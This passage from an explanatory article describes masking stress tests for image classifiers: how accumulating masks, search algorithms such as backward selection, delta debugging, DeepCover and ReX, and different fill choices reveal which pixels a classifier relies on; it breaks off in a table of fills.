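# Stress Testing Perception Systems by Masking Their Inputs Until They Fail

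## What a masking stress test is

A masking stress test measures how much of its input a perception system can lose before its answer fails. A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about the world, like "this is a bus" or "a pedestrian is crossing." The tester hides more of the input, one part at a time, and reruns the system after each step until the statement changes or the remaining input no longer supports it. The test yields the total amount hidden and a list of the hidden parts, which points to the evidence behind the answer.

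The simplest perception system is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Classifiers suit the test because they give a single answer with a numerical score, and a tester can run the same classifier thousands of times.

### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Its first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each a pattern of weights 7 pixels on a side. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the picture resembles the pattern. The sums for one filter, laid out as a grid, form a feature map. The network then sets negative values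 to zero, shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes the maps to the next layer, which has its own filters. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects.

The last layers combine these responses into one score *z* per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

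*p*(class *c*) = exp(*z_c*) / Σ_k exp(*z_k*)

All the probabilities are positive, and they sum to 1 for any input. The probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in it, and the class with the highest confidence is the answer. Confidence is relative because the probabilities have a fixed sum. If a mask lowers the score for "bus", the other classes gain probability even though the picture contains no new evidence for them. Even a plain grey rectangle gets a top class.

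Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. This kind of training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right label, regardless of what in the photograph produced it. High accuracy on buses therefore doesn't show which part of a bus the network uses. The tester wants to know the mechanism, meaning which parts of the input the system uses and through which components. A component is any part of the system that a tester can examine or replace by itself, such as a feature map or a layer, or in a larger system a detector or a tracker.

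### The loop

Masking means removing the information in part of an input while leaving the rest unchanged. A pixel cannot be empty, so the tester has to put something in its place. This is the fill, for example grey, blur or generated background, and the choice of fill can disturb the answer too. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write the operation as

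*E* = *X* · *M* + *A* · (1 − *M*)

where *X* is the image, *A* is the fill, and the mask *M* holds a 1 for each pixel that stays and a 0 for each pixel that goes. The classifier receives *E*.

Before the first run the tester divides the image into parts (squares of a grid, say, or outlined objects), records the answer for the whole image, and writes down a criterion that the answer has to keep meeting. Then the loop begins:

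1. Choose a part that is still visible.
2. Mask it, and leave all earlier masks in place.
3. Run the classifier on the masked image.
4. Record the top class, its confidence, the confidence in the original class, and the share of the image now under the mask.
5. If the criterion still holds, go back to step 1. If it fails, stop.

The failure point is the amount of masking at which the answer first breaks the criterion, so it depends on which criterion the tester chooses. One tester may require only that the top class stay the same, another that the confidence stay above some fixed value. The two failure points can be far apart, as an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows. A standard network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. With all but a very small set of pixels masked, it still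 labelled the photograph "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04.

### Why the masks have to accumulate

It may seem simpler to mask one part, note the drop in confidence, uncover it and move to the next. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a classifier can say "bus" from either the wheels or the lettering on the side, and a tester gets these values:

| What the tester masks | Confidence in "bus" |
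|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 |
| Wheels only | 0.95 |
| Lettering only | 0.94 |
| Wheels and lettering | 0.20 |

Masking only the wheels lowers the classifier's score by 0.02, and masking only the lettering lowers it by 0.03, so a tester who tried them one at a time would probably dismiss both. Masking both lowers it by 0.77. This shows up in the loop's second round, because the wheels are still masked when the loop masks the lettering. Masking the lettering then lowers the score by 0.75, twenty-five times as much as masking it alone.

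*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a minimal example of the same problem. It describes a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one doesn't change the output. Methods that use the slope of the output instead of removing inputs also fail here, because the slope is zero.

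Real classifiers behave like this. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Across 13 networks, they found an average of about 7 to 13 such groups per photograph, each with roughly 5 to 9 patches. The groups can share patches, so they are not all independent cues. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports about five groups per image when any two may share one patch, and only about two when they may share none. Two separate groups are still enough to defeat a test that masks one part at a time, because masking a patch in one group leaves the other intact.

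Because masks accumulate, 49 patches allow 2^49 different combinations, more than 500 trillion. That is too many to test, so the tester needs a search algorithm to choose the masking order.

### Breaking an answer and keeping it

Testers can use the loop to find how little of the input they must remove to change the system's answer, or how little they must keep to preserve it. These two questions are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call the first a "deletion game" and the second a "preservation game".

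The second question leads to the idea of a sufficient subset, a part of the input that preserves the system's answer when everything else is masked. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call a subset *S* sufficient if *f*(*x_S*) ≥ τ, where *f* is the classifier's confidence in the class, *x_S* is the input with everything outside *S* masked, and τ is a threshold fixed beforehand. They also require that no smaller subset inside *S* meet the threshold.

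In the invented bus example, if the background contributes nothing, either the wheels or the lettering alone is enough to keep the answer "bus". The smallest sufficient subset therefore has one cue, and breaking the answer means masking both. A stricter classifier that outputs "bus" only when it has both cues needs two to keep the answer, and masking either one breaks it. A tester who checks only what keeps the answer, or only what breaks it, can mistake one design for the other, even though only the first classifier can lose a cue and still output "bus".

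Dabkowski and Gal show the gap on a photograph of several seals. The region they found sufficient contains little more than parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, yet the classifier's confidence in "seal" was over 90%. The region they had to remove to stop the classifier from answering "seal" was much larger, because it had to cover the evidence for every seal in the picture. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images with an even wider gap, in which a small patch was enough for the classification but removing it did not lower the confidence.

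The two questions are connected by a rule that holds for monotonic classifiers, those for which uncovering more of the image never overturns an answer that a smaller part already supports. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for these classifiers, every region whose removal breaks the answer must overlap every subset of the image that is sufficient to produce it. Image classifiers are not monotonic. In Kelly and Chockler's example, a small set of pixels produced "ladybug", which was also the answer for the full photograph, but uncovering a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. A masking run can encounter the same effect in reverse, losing the answer and then regaining it with less of the image visible, so the definition of the failure point has to include the word "first".

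### Adversarial examples and corruption benchmarks

Two better-known tests also alter images and check for errors. One uses adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to mislead a particular classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes this as a worst-case measure, which uses the most damaging change below a small size limit. The bus is still in full view, so any change of answer is an error. In a masking test, the classifier should eventually fail to recognise the bus, because the mask can cover all of it. The tester wants to learn when the classifier fails and which parts of the bus are hidden at that point.

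If a computer is free to shape the mask pixel by pixel, it may find a pattern that fools the classifier without hiding much of the image. Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask for a photograph of a cup added structured swirls along the rim. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changed an image of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer labelled it correctly. To discourage such patterns, both pairs of researchers push the computer towards smooth masks, and Fong and Vedaldi also draw theirs at low resolution and shift them slightly at random. Large plain patches are less likely to fool the classifier in this way.

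Corruption benchmarks measure average performance under ordinary damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five fixed severities. For each kind, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. They then average the 15 results. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. This score is good for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how much damage makes a classifier fail on a particular photograph. It also doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered, since most of the corruptions cover the whole frame. The fixed severities can also be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026), which draws on ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object itself.

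### Where the test comes from

Researchers studying human vision used masking before testers applied it to deep image classifiers. They removed information from pictures to find out which details people need to recognise an object or a scene. In 1993, Tanaka used a similar procedure to study cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects.

Zeiler and Fergus brought the idea to modern classifiers. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, for each position, recorded the most probable label, the confidence in the correct class and the activity of one feature map. When the square covered a dog's face but left the ball beside it visible, the most probable label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but confidence fell most when the square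 covered a wheel, so the most active feature map was a poor guide to how the classifier recognised the car. Because the square uncovers each region as it moves on, this method tests only one part at a time and would miss both cues on the invented bus.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested a classifier that sorted photographs into 205 kinds of place. They divided each photograph into segments and kept removing whichever segment lowered the correct category's score least, until the classifier got the scene wrong. They called what remained just before the error the "minimal image representation". They then ran the procedure on photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. The minimal images of bedrooms kept the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Those of bookstores kept a bookcase in 96%. These figures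 are good evidence that the classifier relied on objects, although the second version of the test could only keep or remove what the annotators had outlined.

Many variants followed. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 methods that explain a model by removing features. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance to see whether the effect also differs.

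### Debuggers and auditors

Two kinds of people run these tests, and they have different decisions to make. A debugger tests a system to find and repair a fault. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) is a small example. The developers wanted their network to tell individual whales apart by their callosities, the patches of rough skin on the head. They blacked out one square of a photograph after another and mapped the drops in the network's confidence. The map showed that the network was also using water and splashes. Even from a few images, this is a useful lead for a debugger, because it takes little work to crop the photographs closer to the head, retrain the network, and make a new map.

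Debuggers can also mask inputs by hand. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser tool in which the user paints over an object and the program fills the gap with plausible background. After the masts of a few boats were removed from a picture of a dock, the classifier changed its label to "ocean liner". It still labeled a baseball player "ballplayer" when the ball, glove and base were gone. The first result gives a debugger an error to fix. The second is harder to interpret because the player was still in the picture.

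An auditor tests a system to decide whether a claim about it is true. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, polar bears are the only class in a collection photographed on snow, so a classifier can label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow. The claim that it recognises polar bears would then be false despite its perfect accuracy. An auditor could test the claim by masking only the bear, then only the snow, and comparing the classifier's answers. Because the claim covers all the polar bear photographs the system will be given, the auditor needs to test more than one and to choose the criterion before seeing the results. The auditor also has to decide how strong a mechanism must be for the claim to stand, whereas a debugger can start work on the first photograph that looks wrong.

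## How the procedure chooses what to mask next

Masking single pixels instead of 49 patches makes the search for a masking order much harder. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore 2^1024 possible masks, so the tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Guessing a small sufficient subset and then checking it doesn't help much. A strict check has to show that no smaller subset inside the guess also keeps the label, and a guess of 50 pixels contains about 10^15 smaller subsets. Kelly and Chockler classify this check as co-NP-complete. For problems in this class, a counterexample (here, a smaller subset that keeps the label) is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case.

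With a monotonic classifier, if masking each of the 50 pixels on its own changes the answer, masking several at once does too, so 50 runs are enough to show that no smaller subset of them preserves the answer. Image classifiers are not monotonic, so the same 50 runs show only that the subset is 1-minimal, meaning that masking any single pixel changes the answer. Masking two pixels at once might still preserve it.

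### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues paired their definition of a sufficient subset with a search procedure called backward selection. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applies it to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The procedure searches for a minimal set of pixels *S* that satisfies the definition, written here as *f_c*(*x_S*) ≥ τ, where *c* is the class. The tester supplies the image, the classifier, a fill and the threshold τ, for example 0.99. The classifier's score for *c* on the whole image must already reach τ.

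1. Mask one visible pixel, run the classifier, note the confidence and uncover the pixel again. Do this for every visible pixel.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowered the confidence least.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until no pixel is visible, and keep a list of the order.
4. Start again from the fully masked image and restore pixels in reverse order, the last one masked coming back first, until the confidence reaches τ.

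The restored pixels are *S*. The first round takes 1,024 runs of the classifier, the next takes 1,023, and so on, so the cost is

1024 + 1023 + ... + 1 = 1024 · 1025 / 2 = 524,800 evaluations.

Carter and colleagues report 30 to 60 seconds per image, but the number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels. Their photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection in 1,000 classes, measure 299 by 299 pixels, so finding one subset for one of them would take about 4 billion runs.

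The result is always 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single pixel from it drops the confidence below τ. Suppose the restoring stops at 40 pixels. On its way down, the search reached the same 40 pixels and removed the one that mattered least, and the remaining 39 fell short of τ. Removing any other pixel would have left the confidence at least as low.

A different subset of 20 pixels may still exist elsewhere in the image. Backward selection is greedy, so it takes the best single step each time and never undoes one. A pixel that seems useless in round 3 stays masked, even if it would have formed a very small subset with a pixel that is still unmasked in round 900.

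Ties cause a less obvious error. While the network's confidence is close to 1, many pixels can be masked with no measurable effect, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them. For one of Carter and colleagues' networks, a heat map of the pixels that survived longest in CIFAR-10 images showed a strong concentration along the bottom border, which they traced to the tie-breaking rule. An auditor who took that map at face value would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the bottom edge of the images.

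### Following the slope instead

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues calculated which pixels to mask instead of testing each one separately. Let *G* be a mask that holds 1 for a masked pixel and 0 for a visible one, so that the classifier receives *X* · (1 − *G*), with masked pixels set to zero. One backward pass through the network, the operation used in training to adjust weights, gives the slope of the confidence for each entry of *G*. A strongly negative slope means that fading the pixel slightly would lower the confidence. The algorithm, Batched Gradient SIS (for "sufficient input subsets"), masks the *k* pixels with the highest slopes, recalculates all the slopes, and repeats until the whole image is masked. It then restores the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

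With *k* = 100, an image of 89,401 pixels takes about 900 slope calculations instead of 4 billion runs. Carter and colleagues processed 32 images at a time in one to two minutes, using ten graphics cards.

This speed makes the algorithm less precise. A slope measures the effect of starting to fade a pixel, and removing the pixel completely can have quite a different effect. The algorithm also masks 100 pixels using slopes it calculated while all 100 were visible, so it misses any dependence between them. The result is still sufficient, because the restoring stage runs the classifier and doesn't stop below τ. However, it isn't guaranteed to be 1-minimal, because the last block alone can restore up to 99 unnecessary pixels.

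The two searches also select pixels in different locations. On CIFAR-10, the batched version returned subsets that lay mostly along the image edges, while exact backward selection on the same photographs produced a different distribution. Both sets of results met the threshold. A map of pixel locations therefore depends on both the classifier and the search, and anyone debugging the classifier should check whether a pattern also appears with a different search algorithm before attributing it to the classifier.

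### Delta debugging

Backward selection tests irrelevant pixels repeatedly before it masks them. Delta debugging avoids much of this repetition by masking whole groups of pixels first. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed it for software testing, to find which short piece of a long input makes a program crash. The procedure cuts pieces out of the input as long as the program still crashes.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's label in place of the crash. It masks internal units of the network, but the steps are the same for image patches. The tester supplies a list *S* of all the units and a criterion, such as an unchanged top class.

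1. Divide *S* into *n* groups of nearly equal size, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Mask one group and run the classifier.
3. If the label survives, discard that group for good and return to step 1 with *n* = 2.
4. If the label changes, uncover the group and try the next one.
5. If no group can go, double *n*, up to the number of units left, and return to step 1. If each group already holds a single unit, stop.

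Take eight units and a classifier that keeps its label only while units 2 and 4 are both visible:

| Run | Masked in this run | Left visible | Label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | changes | uncover |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | survives | discard 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | changes | uncover |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | changes | uncover; *n* becomes 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | survives | discard 1 |
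| 6 | 2, 3 | 4 | changes | uncover |
| 7 | 4 | 2, 3 | changes | uncover; *n* becomes 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3, 4 | changes | uncover |
| 9 | 3 | 2, 4 | survives | discard 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | changes | uncover |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | changes | stop with {2, 4} |

Runs 8 and 10 repeat images the classifier has already received, so a program that stores its results needs only nine runs. Backward selection would take 8 + 7 + ... + 1 = 36 runs.

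An even simpler method needs fewer runs on this small example. A tester could go through the units once, mask each in turn, and uncover it only if the label changes, which takes 8 runs. Delta debugging needs fewer runs on long lists with few essential units, where one early success can discard hundreds of units at once. If the classifier is not monotonic, a unit that looked essential at the start may become removable after others have been masked. A single pass misses this because it never returns to a unit, but delta debugging tests every remaining unit by itself before it stops, so its result is 1-minimal. Khadka and colleagues use the single pass only for networks in which each unit adds to the final score independently of the rest.

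For *M* units, the number of runs grows as *M* log *M* in favourable cases and as *M*² in the worst case, when the essential units are so spread out that tests on large groups rarely succeed.

The usual error comes from how the search groups the units. Suppose unit 1 alone would keep the label, and units 7 and 8 together would also keep it. The first run masks units 1 to 4, the label survives, and the search ends with {7, 8}. This subset is 1-minimal but twice as large as necessary. If the tester had numbered the units in the opposite order, the search would have found the single unit. An unchanged top class is also a weak criterion, as the washbasin photograph showed. A tester who wants a stricter one can use *f_c* ≥ τ instead without changing the other steps.

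### Ranking pixels and restoring them in order

Backward selection and delta debugging progressively shrink the visible part of a single image. Other methods first test the system on many differently masked copies of the image, use the results to score every pixel, and then search for a sufficient subset of pixels.

One way to score pixels also comes from software testing. In statistical fault localization, a programmer runs a faulty program on many inputs and records which statements each run executed. A statement that appears often in failed runs and seldom in successful ones is suspicious. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) applies this to images with a tool named DeepCover. It makes 2,000 copies of the image with different pixels masked at random and records whether each copy keeps the original label. It then counts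 how often each pixel was visible and how often it was masked, separately for copies that kept the label and copies that lost it. A pixel ranks high if it tends to be visible in copies that kept the label and masked in copies that lost it. In an invented case with 1,000 copies of each outcome, a pixel on a dog's face that was visible in 800 copies that kept the label and 400 that lost it would rank higher than a pixel of sky that was visible in about 600 of each.

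The counts are informative only if both outcomes are common, so DeepCover starts by masking a fifth of the pixels and adjusts the mask size after each copy. If the copy keeps its label, the next mask grows by a sixth of the image, and if it loses its label, the next mask shrinks by the same amount.

The second stage starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns. It outputs the restored pixels. DeepCover needed at most 10% of the pixels for nearly 40% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of copies and the number of pixels. When Sun and colleagues reduced the copies from 2,000 to 200, the output grew by only 3% of the image on average.

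They also tested the ranking on images where they knew the right answer. They pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated pictures, chosen so that the classifiers answered "red panda", and compared the highest-ranked pixels with the pasted patch. They scored each comparison by dividing the shared area by the combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. DeepCover usually found the right place, reaching 0.5 in 76.7% of the images, against 70.7% for the next best method. It seldom matched the patch's outline closely, reaching 0.7 in only 9.8%. RISE, which ranks a pixel by the classifier's average confidence on the randomly masked copies that show it, reached 0.7 in 25.7%.

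Sun and colleagues concede that their subsets may not be minimal. The procedure restores high-ranking pixels first, and pixels restored later may make some of them redundant by the time the label returns. They add that people tend to prefer explanations with some redundancy. This is a reasonable defence for a picture shown to a user, but a tester who wants to know how little the classifier needs should add a last pass that masks each restored pixel again.

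#### Causal responsibility

DeepCover chooses its masks at random, without using the results of earlier masks. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that uses each result to choose what to mask next. ReX ranks pixels by causal responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of pixels in the smallest minimal sufficient subset that contains it, or 0 if no such subset contains it. The exact value is as hard to compute as the subsets themselves, so ReX estimates it with rectangles.

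ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the classifier on every combination of them except the blank and full images, which takes 14 runs. A rectangle that is enough by itself to keep the label has responsibility 1. If keeping the label takes two rectangles together, each has responsibility 1/2. ReX then cuts each responsible rectangle into four and repeats the test inside it. Where the label depends on a pair, it divides one rectangle while leaving the other whole, then does the reverse. It stops dividing when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels.

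A single set of cuts may not reveal which parts of the image matter most. If the evidence is in the middle, for example, all four quarters matter equally, and ReX has to start again with different cuts. It repeats the whole process from random starting points, 20 in Kelly and Chockler's experiments, and averages the results into one ranking. ReX then restores pixels in rank order until the label returns, as DeepCover does.

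The number of runs grows in proportion to 2^*s* · *n* · *N*, where *s* is the number of rectangles per cut, *n* is the number of pixels and *N* is the number of starting points. With *s* fixed at 4, the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the image. The resulting subsets covered 3 to 5% of the image on average.

The saving depends on the assumption that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. This assumption could fail when important pixels are scattered among unimportant ones, because no rectangle would then hold enough of them to keep the label. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially in adversarial images, but say that they don't encounter it in practice. That is weak reassurance for an auditor, who may be looking for the strange, sparse evidence that backward selection finds and rectangles can miss.

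Kelly and Chockler test how much the ranking matters by using the same restoring step with three different rankings. Every ranking led to sufficient subsets, because restoring pixels in any order eventually brings the label back, but the subsets differed greatly in size. ReX's ranking needed about 2,200 pixels on average, or 4% of the image. The ranking from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies, needed about 7,000. Grad-CAM ranks regions by slopes inside the network, and its ranking needed about 2,600 pixels on one classifier and 30,500 on another. A large restored subset may therefore be the result of a poor ranking, so a tester should try another ranking before concluding that the classifier uses a lot of evidence.

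### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

The searches described so far look for sufficient sets, which are pixels that are enough to keep the label. Kelly and Chockler add two other kinds of set, so that a tester can also identify pixels that change the label when masked. A necessary set changes the label when it alone is masked, and no smaller set inside it does so. A complete set is enough to keep the label and also changes it when masked, and no smaller set inside it does both.

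Each definition can require a minimum confidence. A set is δ-confident if the classifier's confidence is at least δ times its confidence on the original image. A stricter kind of sufficient set must keep the label in several contexts, for instance no matter which other pixels are visible. This excludes cases like the ladybug that the classifier relabeled as a newt when a few more pixels appeared.

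To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler add pixels to a blank image in ReX's rank order while removing the same pixels from a copy of the original. The search stops when the first image has the original label with enough confidence and the second no longer has that label. This takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50. The result is approximate because the rank order determines which sets the search considers.

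The classifier's label after masking is useful by itself. Masking the complete set for an image of a colobus monkey, mostly its muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier apparently uses the muzzle to distinguish the two species, while something else in the picture supports "monkey". For the washbasin image, the classifier labeled the remaining pixels "toilet seat".

Complete sets also show how much of an image affects the confidence without deciding the label. The classifier's confidence was about 0.76 on the washbasin's complete set, higher than the 0.6 on the whole photograph. Kelly and Chockler then added pixels until the confidence matched the original, by which point 82% of the image was visible. With ReX's ranking, this exact match took about 53% of an image on average, compared with 4% for a sufficient set.

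### Letting an optimiser shape the mask

The searches above treat each pixel as either visible or masked. A soft mask instead gives each pixel *u* a value *m*(*u*) between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0.5 removes it halfway. The confidence then changes smoothly with the mask, so the whole mask can be improved at once by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments also used to train networks.

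Fong and Vedaldi write the deletion game as the search for a mask that minimises

λ · Σ_u (1 − *m*(*u*)) + *f_c*(Φ(*x*; *m*))

where Φ(*x*; *m*) is the image after masking. The sum measures how much the mask removes, the other term is the confidence that remains, and λ sets the price of removal. For the preservation game they minimise λ · Σ_u *m*(*u*) − *f_c*(Φ(*x*; *m*)), which charges for every pixel that stays and rewards confidence. Their safeguards against patterns that fool the network enter the formula as a penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values and an average of the confidence over small shifts. The mask itself has only 28 by 28 values.

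The optimiser takes 300 steps and outputs a map of soft values, which the tester can check by editing the image. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Masking a box there raised the confidence from 0.717 to 0.850, while masking a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

Neither formula contains a threshold. The optimiser balances mask size against confidence, and changing λ changes that balance. A preservation mask may therefore fail to preserve the label, either before or after the tester rounds its soft values to 0 and 1.

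SEAMS, a method from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, changes both the goal and the mask. The optimiser no longer pushes the confidence as high as possible. It tries to reproduce the output *y\** that the network gave for the original image, whether this is a class probability or an internal description of the picture, by minimising

average of ‖*g*(*x̃*) − *y\**‖² + λα

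where *g* is the chosen output and *x̃* the masked image, to which the program applies random crops, rotations and colour changes. The number α is a budget for how much may stay visible, and the optimiser adjusts it too. Each pixel has a positive value *u*, and its place in the mask is α · *u* / mean(*u*), with anything above 1 cut off at 1. Because of the division by the mean, raising one pixel's value lowers everyone else's. The pixels compete for the budget, and most end up near 0 or 1 without a separate rounding step. For the fill, SEAMS mixes a strongly distorted copy of the same image with a blurred one.

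Trędowicz and colleagues compared methods by keeping only each one's top 10% of pixels and estimating the rest from their surroundings. SEAMS retained an average probability of 74.2% for the original class on one network and 76.3% on another, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best competing method. The results varied widely between images.

The search is slow, at about 40 seconds per image, and running it longer doesn't always improve the score. In a comparison of running times, 50 steps took 4.9 seconds and scored 79.6% on the 10% test, while 500 steps took 49.4 seconds and scored 73.1%. The longer run produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels and so gives less guidance on which ones to include in the 10%. The researchers describe the masks as showing what is sufficient when combined with this particular fill.

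### Costs and claims

The searches are easier to compare on one image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a separate unit. The figures for delta debugging are only order-of-magnitude estimates derived from its growth rates.

| Search | Cost | What a tester may claim for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 1.26 billion runs | It reaches τ, and no single pixel can go |
| Batched gradient, blocks of 100 | about 500 slope calculations, plus up to 500 runs to restore blocks | It reaches τ |
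| Delta debugging | 0.8 million to 2.5 billion runs | It keeps the label, and no single pixel can go |
| DeepCover | 2,000 runs, plus up to 50,176 to restore pixels | It keeps the label |
| ReX | seconds on a fast graphics card | It keeps the label |
| Soft masks | 300 steps for Fong and Vedaldi, 6,000 runs for SEAMS at 500 steps | It balances size against the output; the label needs a separate run |

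These claims hold only for the image and fill tested, and they don't imply that the subset is the smallest in the image. Testers reduce the number of runs needed for backward selection and delta debugging by masking patches instead of pixels. With 49 patches, backward selection takes only 1,225 runs, but the result can't be finer than a patch.

### Cues that can replace each other

Suppose either of two cues is enough for the label, like the wheels and the lettering on the invented bus. Backward selection masks the background, then the cue whose loss lowers the model's confidence less, and returns the other. Delta debugging returns whichever cue remains after its grouping. Both results are correct as sufficient subsets, but neither shows that the other cue would also have been enough.

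The batched gradient search can do worse. When both cues are visible, the confidence may be at its ceiling, where all slopes are close to zero, as in the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues. The algorithm can then mask both cues early, in the same block. To recover the label, it has to restore everything it masked after them, so the subset ends up including a lot of background. This can't be common on ImageNet, where the subsets averaged about 9% of the image, but an unusually large subset is a reason to try another search.

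Rankings work better here because they score each cue under many different masks. Suppose DeepCover's random copies hide each cue independently half of the time. The label survives unless both cues are hidden, so three quarters of the copies keep it. Each cue is visible in two thirds of the copies that keep the label and in none that lose it, while a background pixel is visible in half of each group, so both cues rank above the background. But because the cues have equal scores, the restoring stage brings back their pixels in mixed order, and the final subset can contain most of both cues when one would have been enough.

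With a soft mask, the preservation game shows one cue and the deletion game shows both. Fong and Vedaldi start the deletion game from a circular mask that already suppresses the class. This helps here because the optimiser doesn't start near the maximum class score, where the slopes are flat.

As with the two bus classifiers, a tester has to compare a sufficient set with a necessary one to learn whether either of two cues is enough on its own or both are needed. Finding only a complete set would not show this, because a complete set contains both cues in either case.

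### Images with several sufficient subsets

Jiang and colleagues found averages of 7 to 13 patch groups per photograph, which suggests that a photograph rarely has only one such subset. To find more, Carter and colleagues permanently mask each subset they find and repeat the search on the rest of the image until the remaining pixels are no longer enough to reach τ.

The subsets found in this way never share a pixel, and their number depends on which one the search finds first. For example, an image might have four patches, a to d, and a classifier might accept any of the pairs {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, d}. If the search finds {a, b} first, no sufficient subset remains and it reports one. If it finds {b, c} first, {a, d} is still there and it reports two. The image therefore has at least as many sufficient subsets as the search reports.

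ReX averages the results from its starting points into a single ranking, which can hide a weaker alternative. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of the middle. After a few starting points, the ranking had a peak on either side of the person. After 100, the area around the rear tyre dominated and the other peak had faded, although a separate search of the map could still find it. They extracted two subsets from one ranking: the rear tyre, which was enough by itself, and an area around the front tyre that also included a tiny piece of the rear one. The final run of the classifier confirms that the rear tyre is enough for the label, but it doesn't show that the classifier recognised the bus by its rear tyre, because the front of the bus was also visible in the full photograph.

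Repeating an optimised search from different random starts is an easy way to look for alternatives. When Trędowicz and colleagues did this with SEAMS, two masks for the same network and image shared about 60% of their combined area, so roughly a quarter of each lay outside the other. Masks for two different kinds of network shared only 13%. The random start explains some of the variation, but most of the difference between the networks seems to be real. A subset from one network is therefore poor evidence about another.

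Some kinds of image may have only one explanation. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, applied ReX to classifiers of brain scans and of skin lesions and report no images with multiple explanations in their data. An auditor of such a classifier can rely more on a single subset, although ReX's search is approximate and could have missed others.

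## What to put in place of the masked pixels

Every search described so far runs the classifier on images that are part photograph and part fill, so its output can depend on the fill as well as on the visible pixels. With text, a tester can delete a word and close the gap, but a convolutional network, which slides filters across an image, needs a number at every position. It applies its weights to the fill values just as it does to the original pixels.

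Setting masked pixels to zero can create a false edge at the border of the mask, even though zero times any weight is zero. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. On an evenly lit wall, where both pixels are 0.8, the result is 0. If the tester sets the right-hand pixel to zero, the result becomes 0.8, which is how the filter responds to a real edge. Networks also add fixed constants to their sums, so a region of zeros can still produce activity in later layers. Zero doesn't always mean black, either. Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, so zero stands for that average, a shade of grey.

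### What each fill removes and adds

| Fill | What it removes | False evidence it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | All content | Dark shapes with sharp edges |
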